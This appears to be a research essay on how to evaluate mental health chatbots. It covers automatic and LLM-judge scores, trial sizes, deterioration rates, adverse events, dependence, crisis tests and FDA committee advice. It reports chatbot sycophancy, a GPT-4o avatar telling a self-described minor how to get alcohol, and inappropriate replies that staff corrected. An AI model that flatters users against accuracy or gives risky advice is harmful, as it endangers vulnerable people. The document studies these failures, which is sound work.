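A paper can report both ratings and outcomes but take them from different conversations. In *HealMe*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared their chatbot for reworking negative thoughts with two general models. ChatGPT played the clients in 300 test cases, and two psychologists rated the dialogues from 0 to 3. Six volunteers then talked with the models, two with each, and filled in the PANAS mood questionnaire before and after. Two more people sat in the same room without a chatbot and filled in the questionnaire twice, 30 minutes apart.

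| | Overall rating, simulated clients | Change in negative feelings, real people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 1.68 | 44% |
| LLaMA2 | 1.75 | 21% |
| HealMe | 2.13 | 41% |
| No chatbot | – | 10% |

The lowest-rated model had the largest change in mood, but with only two people per model, the table gives no real evidence on whether ratings predict benefit. Even if ratings and mood were unrelated, three models would fall into the same order on both one time in six. The percentages also count a worsening in mood the same as an improvement. Participants were asked how they had felt over the past week, which a three-round conversation can't change.

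Xiao and colleagues kept the volunteers' conversations private, so nobody scored them. They did have GPT-4 rate the simulated dialogues used to train HealMe. Its average empathy rating was 3 out of 3, while the human average was 2.26. GPT-4 therefore gave practically every dialogue full marks, and a score that is the same for every conversation can't predict who recovers.

The study of MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, comes closer to linking conversations with outcomes because it measured both. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, 106 smokers each had one conversation with MIBot. A program based on GPT-4o then labelled every message. It calculated the share of MIBot's messages that fitted motivational interviewing and the share of the smokers' relevant messages that favoured change. The smokers' confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 out of 10 before the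 conversation to 4.5 a week later. The main text doesn't report whether smokers with better-scoring conversations gained more confidence.

The researchers published the transcripts, labels and survey answers, so others can calculate the correlation between the labels and the answers. It might not be very informative, because there are few poor conversations to compare with good ones. The score for MIBot's messages averaged 98%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The smokers' own language varied far more, but a smoker who talks about quitting may have arrived more ready to quit. Confidence is also not a symptom, and the study had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

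In the paper, MIBot scored higher than good human counselling sessions on the automatic measure (98% against 92%). But on a questionnaire about empathy, the smokers gave it an average of 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for human nurses in an earlier study. The nurses had different patients, so this is only a hint that following the method closely may not make people feel better understood.

Some research on human therapy also doesn't link sessions to changes in symptoms. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 1,573 sessions. They related the therapists' behaviour to how much clients disclosed and how much emotion they expressed during the sessions. Clients who open up may recover sooner, but that too needs testing.

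### A trial that keeps the transcripts

A randomised trial of a chatbot could test whether automatic text scores are linked to changes in symptoms, at little extra cost, if the researchers kept the transcripts. Participants would have to agree to this at the start, and the researchers would specify the text scores and the main outcome before collecting data. For example, they could give all participants the PHQ-9 at the start and after two and eight weeks.

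Users who already feel better write more cheerful messages and get more cheerful replies, so improvement can affect the conversation scores. Scoring conversations from the first two weeks and using the scores to predict the change in PHQ-9 from week two to week eight would reduce this problem. Clinicians and LLM judges should score the transcripts without seeing the questionnaire answers. The analysis should also adjust for each user's PHQ-9 score at week two and how much they wrote, since both could affect the conversation and the recovery.

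BLEU and ROUGE-L need reference replies, which don't exist for new conversations. Counsellors could write them for ten messages from each of 194 users, but these 1,940 replies would take about 160 hours at five minutes each. Perplexity and the LLM judges don't need reference replies.

The number of users depends on how strong a correlation the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% level, they need about

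n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the two-sided 5% significance level, a study needs 85 people if the correlation is 0.3, 194 if it is 0.2 and 783 if it is 0.1. A correlation of 0.2 is modest. If the standard deviation of the change in PHQ-9 is 5 points, a user whose conversations score one standard deviation above average would be expected to improve by one point more than the average user.

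The 194 people must all have used the chatbot and returned the final questionnaire, so a trial that loses a fifth of its participants needs about 240 in the chatbot group. Measurement error raises the number much further. Huang and colleagues' judge correlated at 0.56 with a practitioner, when a perfect judge would have reached about 0.78. Its correlation with the true quality of a conversation is therefore roughly 0.56 / 0.78, or 0.72. The change in PHQ-9 is noisy too. If scores at the beginning and end correlate at 0.6 and each has a retest reliability of 0.84, the reliability of the change is (0.84 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.6. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as

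0.2 × 0.72 × √0.6 = 0.11

and detecting it would take about 630 users. With 194 users, the study would be likely to succeed only if the true correlation were about 0.36 or higher. A null result from a small study would therefore say little about whether good conversations help.

Kai's trial had 336 people in the chatbot group, enough to detect an observed correlation of about 0.15 if they all returned their questionnaires. If the company kept the conversations and the students' consent covers this use, its researchers could run the analysis without recruiting anyone. Outside researchers should do the scoring because the company has an interest in the result.

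Even a clear correlation among Kai's users would show only that users with higher scores tend to recover more. To test whether raising the score helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbot versions with different scores, such as the current version and its predecessor. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in PHQ-9 between two versions takes about 390 people in each group. Including a lower-scoring version also avoids MIBot's problem of having almost no low scores to compare.

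Comparing two versions of a chatbot is weak evidence that a score predicts recovery, because the better-scoring version would have an even chance of coming out ahead if the score were worthless. A developer with many users could compare several versions at once, each with a few hundred people, and add new versions as it releases them. After about ten comparisons, the developer could see whether larger gains in the score usually go with larger gains in recovery. If they did, developers could use the score to choose between similar versions without running a trial each time. They would still have reason to check outcomes when a new version differs greatly from the old ones, since some drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats turned out to increase deaths.

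## Harms that symptom scores can miss

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for eight weeks. On the PHQ-9, 80 of them improve by 4 points and 20 get worse by 6. The average change is (80 × −4 + 20 × 6) / 100 = −2, so a paper that reports only the average will show a 2-point improvement. But a fifth of the users got worse by more than 5 points, the usual minimal important difference.

Those 20 people might have got worse without the chatbot, because some people with depression deteriorate whatever they do. If 20 of 100 people in a control group also got worse, the chatbot probably didn't cause the deterioration. If only 8 did, it may have caused the other 12 cases.

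### Counting people who got worse

The deterioration rate is the share of people whose questionnaire score worsens by more than a set amount, and it depends heavily on that amount. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* (2023), a trial of a non-chatbot app, reports two rates for the PHQ-9 after eight weeks. Scores worsened by any amount for 27.6% of app users and 44.4% of controls, but by more than the minimal important difference for only 7.9% and 13%. Many of the smaller changes are probably measurement error, so the stricter rate is more useful.

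People who feel worse may also stop answering. At the trial's follow-up assessment, 211 of the 523 app users gave usable answers, and 19 of them (9%) had deteriorated. If a fifth of the 312 missing users had deteriorated, the rate among all app users would be about 16%.

Some deterioration is normal even when a treatment works. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (2018) pooled individual participants' data from trials of online therapy without a therapist. It found clinically significant deterioration in 5.8% of users and 9.1% of controls. For mental health apps, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, by Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, gives a pooled rate of 6.7%.

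Trials can also record adverse events, which are unwanted occurrences during a study, whether or not the treatment caused them. Serious ones include deaths and hospital admissions. Only 55 of the 171 app trials that Linardon and colleagues examined reported adverse events.

ReachMD reports that in the Kai trial, 4 of the 336 chatbot users and 5 of the 331 students in group therapy had a minor, temporary increase in distress. There were no serious adverse events, and nobody left because of an adverse event. These counts must leave out many students in group therapy who became more anxious. In the companion paper by Shoshani and colleagues, which probably covers most of the same students, the average GAD-7 anxiety score of the 324 students in group therapy rose from 7.47 to 8.65. That is a total increase of about 380 points, and five students could have contributed at most 105 of them.

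The companion paper also reports how many students fell below the clinical range of the GAD-7, but not how many rose into it. In the Kai group, 237 students started below the cut-off of 10, and some may well have ended above it.

Studies of generative chatbots generally report little about adverse events. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies. Only two reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined the term. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no serious adverse event that researchers had attributed to a chatbot, but many of the studies it covers gave no information about such events.

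According to a summary of the paper by Heinz and colleagues, closer monitoring in the Therabot trial led staff to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff corrected the chatbot roughly once per 2,000 messages. That rate is low, but the 13 corrections occurred among only about 100 users.

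Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee that staff had monitored every message in near real time, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The trial therefore tested the chatbot with staff monitoring. Without it, a public version could have the same effect on average symptoms but leave replies like the 13 bad ones uncorrected.

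### Dependence, isolation and false beliefs

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have no items on whether someone has stopped seeing friends, feels unable to cope without the chatbot, or has come to believe something untrue. A lonely user might feel less down and less worried while all three are happening.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured some of these effects in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom work for OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

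The table lists the scales and the regression coefficients for daily time spent with the chatbot. A positive coefficient means that people who used it for longer had higher final scores, after adjustment for their starting scores. The starting averages for dependence and problematic use come from the end of the first week.

| | Scale | Starting average | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
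| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| Time and contact with other people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1–5 (1–4 in one passage) | 1.20 | 0.04 |

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. These links were statistically significant, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Someone whose social life was already shrinking might use ChatGPT more as a result.

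Across the whole group, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. A study with only a loneliness scale would have reported an improvement and missed the decline in contact. Neither change is clearly due to ChatGPT, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause. Participants assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Loneliness and dependence can therefore move in opposite directions, so a trial needs to measure both. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage disappeared among people who talked for longer.

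The effects were small, but the study may understate the risk to heavy users of companion chatbots. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and few reported much dependence. They were also members of the public doing a daily task, not people who had sought help.

Trials of mental health chatbots could use the same scales, but neither of the two Kai papers reports results from them. Shoshani and colleagues treated loneliness as a baseline characteristic and did not report whether it changed. They found that 76% of users wanted to continue with Kai after the trial, which could reflect satisfaction, reliance or both.

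Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied reliance over a longer period. They interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them with diaries, group discussions and final interviews over six months. Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments, and moved to personal problems without noticing. One realised it only when a conversation with the chatbot upset them.

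Participants described becoming dependent on the chatbot and said it confirmed only their own side of a dispute, yet many kept using it. Most also said it filled gaps left by therapists and friends rather than replacing them. The sample is too small and selective to show how common dependence is, but these accounts suggest that a four-week study may end before the problem is visible.

Vecchione and colleagues also cite newer work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In one study, training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed that they were vulnerable. In another, sustained use of sycophantic chatbots was associated with declining satisfaction with human company. If these findings hold, training a chatbot to score higher for empathy could make it more sycophantic.

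False beliefs are the hardest of these harms to detect with a symptom scale. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an opinion article, describes reports of a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. It argues that users can deteriorate even when none of the chatbot's replies is unsafe, for example by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively and withdrawing from people. Such reports can't establish how often users deteriorate in this way or whether the chatbot caused it.

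A user who becomes convinced of having a special mission might feel energetic and hopeful, and so get a better PHQ-9 score. The Ash study's question about special abilities partly covers this harm. A more thorough check would be to give real users a delusions questionnaire, like the one Qiu and colleagues gave to simulated clients, and count how many got reliably worse.

### Why crises need their own tests

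Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a crisis during a trial and the chatbot responds badly. A trial with 336 users, the size of the Kai group, would have a 71% chance of including no such case. If no events occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 336 people that is 0.9%, or about 9,000 people in a million users.

A trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles the rate of a harmful event from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Many trials also exclude the people most at risk. The PHQ-9 can't make up for these limits, because it has a question about thoughts of self-harm over the past two weeks but none about how the chatbot responded to them.

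Crises are rare in ordinary use, but a scripted crisis test includes one in every conversation. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) tested a talking avatar that ran on GPT-4o. Two psychotherapists played users in 12 short conversations each, six about suicide and six about alcohol or drugs. Some prompts were direct, such as a personal story of despair. Others hid the risk behind a request for statistics, a question about famous people or a cover story, such as the user claiming to be a police officer.

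Two other psychotherapists watched the recordings and scored the avatar from 1 to 5 on following guidelines, recognising risk, offering resources, avoiding harmful discussions and empathy. A score of 2 counted as critical and 1 as highly critical. Seven of the 24 conversations (29%) contained a critical response and three (12.5%) a highly critical one. With so few conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49% for critical responses and from 4% to 31% for highly critical ones.

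In one conversation, a user who claimed to be underage asked how to get alcohol for a birthday. The avatar suggested that the user's parents or an 18-year-old sister could buy it, and wished the user a wonderful birthday. The reply was friendly, and a reader judging only fluency might have rated it highly.

The therapists who had played the users noticed none of this. After every conversation, they gave the avatar the lowest possible score for providing risky information. Rolvien and colleagues suggest that taking part may have made the therapists less critical, and that they were judging the conversation as a whole while the raters looked for specific faults. Even experienced therapists missed faults while they were talking, so a user's own feedback is a poor safety check.

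The raters' agreement is hard to judge. They gave the same score in only 13 of 60 comparisons, but each had watched a different therapist's conversations, so some of the disagreement could come from differences in how the avatar behaved. The avatar's failure rate is also weak evidence about current systems, because the avatar ran on GPT-4o, an old model, with only a short set of instructions and no separate program to detect risk. The same procedure would work just as well on a newer chatbot.

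Word-overlap metrics can't replace a test for harmful replies. Suppose a counsellor's reference reply to a suicidal user is "If you might act on these thoughts tonight, please call 988 now", where 988 is the American crisis line. A chatbot that copies the sentence but gets the number wrong scores 0.83 on BLEU and 0.92 on ROUGE-L, because 11 of its 12 words match.

A reply can also be accurate but leave out the most important step. When a tester asked where to get a powerful anaesthetic, the avatar warned that the drug was dangerous and recommended speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. A counsellor might also have asked whether the user was thinking of suicide. The avatar didn't, and the rater gave it only 2 out of 5 for offering resources.

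*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), a systematic review, found inadequate crisis detection in 21 of 27 studies, though the studies ranged from interviews with five people to large trials. It also describes safeguards that harmed users by cutting off a conversation at a critical moment. Crisis tests should therefore include harmless conversations that sound alarming and count how often the chatbot ends them.

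A few dozen scripted conversations are too few to rule out less common failures. A chatbot that passed all 24 of Rolvien and colleagues' conversations could still fail up to about 12% of similar ones, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 conversations without a failure. Three-minute conversations also miss the slow drift that Vecchione and colleagues describe, so developers need long simulated conversations and records of real use too.

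### What regulators ask for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require for generative AI devices that treat mental illness. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The discussion centred on a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

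The committee's advice on weaknesses in existing trials does not bind the FDA. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members felt that waiting lists may not be ideal control groups. Therabot's trial, which Jacobson presented at the meeting, used one. Members also wanted participants who resemble real patients, and statistical analyses that account for adverse events and false negatives (crises the chatbot fails to detect). According to the signed minutes, trials should measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and testing should begin under a clinician's supervision.

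Members wanted stricter requirements for a chatbot sold without a prescription. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. They also discussed requiring evidence that such a chatbot works as well as one with human involvement. For children and adolescents, they asked for large trials run by specialists.

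The committee wanted manufacturers to track symptoms, adverse events, signs of overuse and changes in the chatbot's performance after release. Tracking performance matters because developers keep updating their models, so a trial of one version may not apply to the next. Jacobson argued that developers should run continuous tests themselves while the FDA audits the process. Two speakers from MIT wanted manufacturers to give outside researchers access to test the chatbots in simulated crises, which would make it harder for a company to overlook its own chatbot's faults.

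In May 2026, Olisaeloka and colleagues wrote that the FDA was still considering how to oversee these tools. They added that several American states had passed laws on the use of chatbots in clinical care, and that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those used in healthcare.

These demands may not apply to many of the chatbots people use. *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin on the FDA meeting from the law firm AGG, identifies the key question as whether mental health chatbots should count as medical devices. Companies can describe their products as general wellness tools, which face lighter rules if the FDA considers them low-risk. Thomas Hull of Slingshot, the company behind Ash, told the committee that existing rules deal with the main risks of such products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect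 that the distinction is flawed because users with mild problems can quickly fall into crisis.

None of the safety alerts in the Spring Health pilot by Graupensperger and colleagues was urgent, which fits Hull's view. But the pilot included only 125 people over two weeks, so the true rate of urgent cases could still be above 2%, even among the lower-risk users it admitted.
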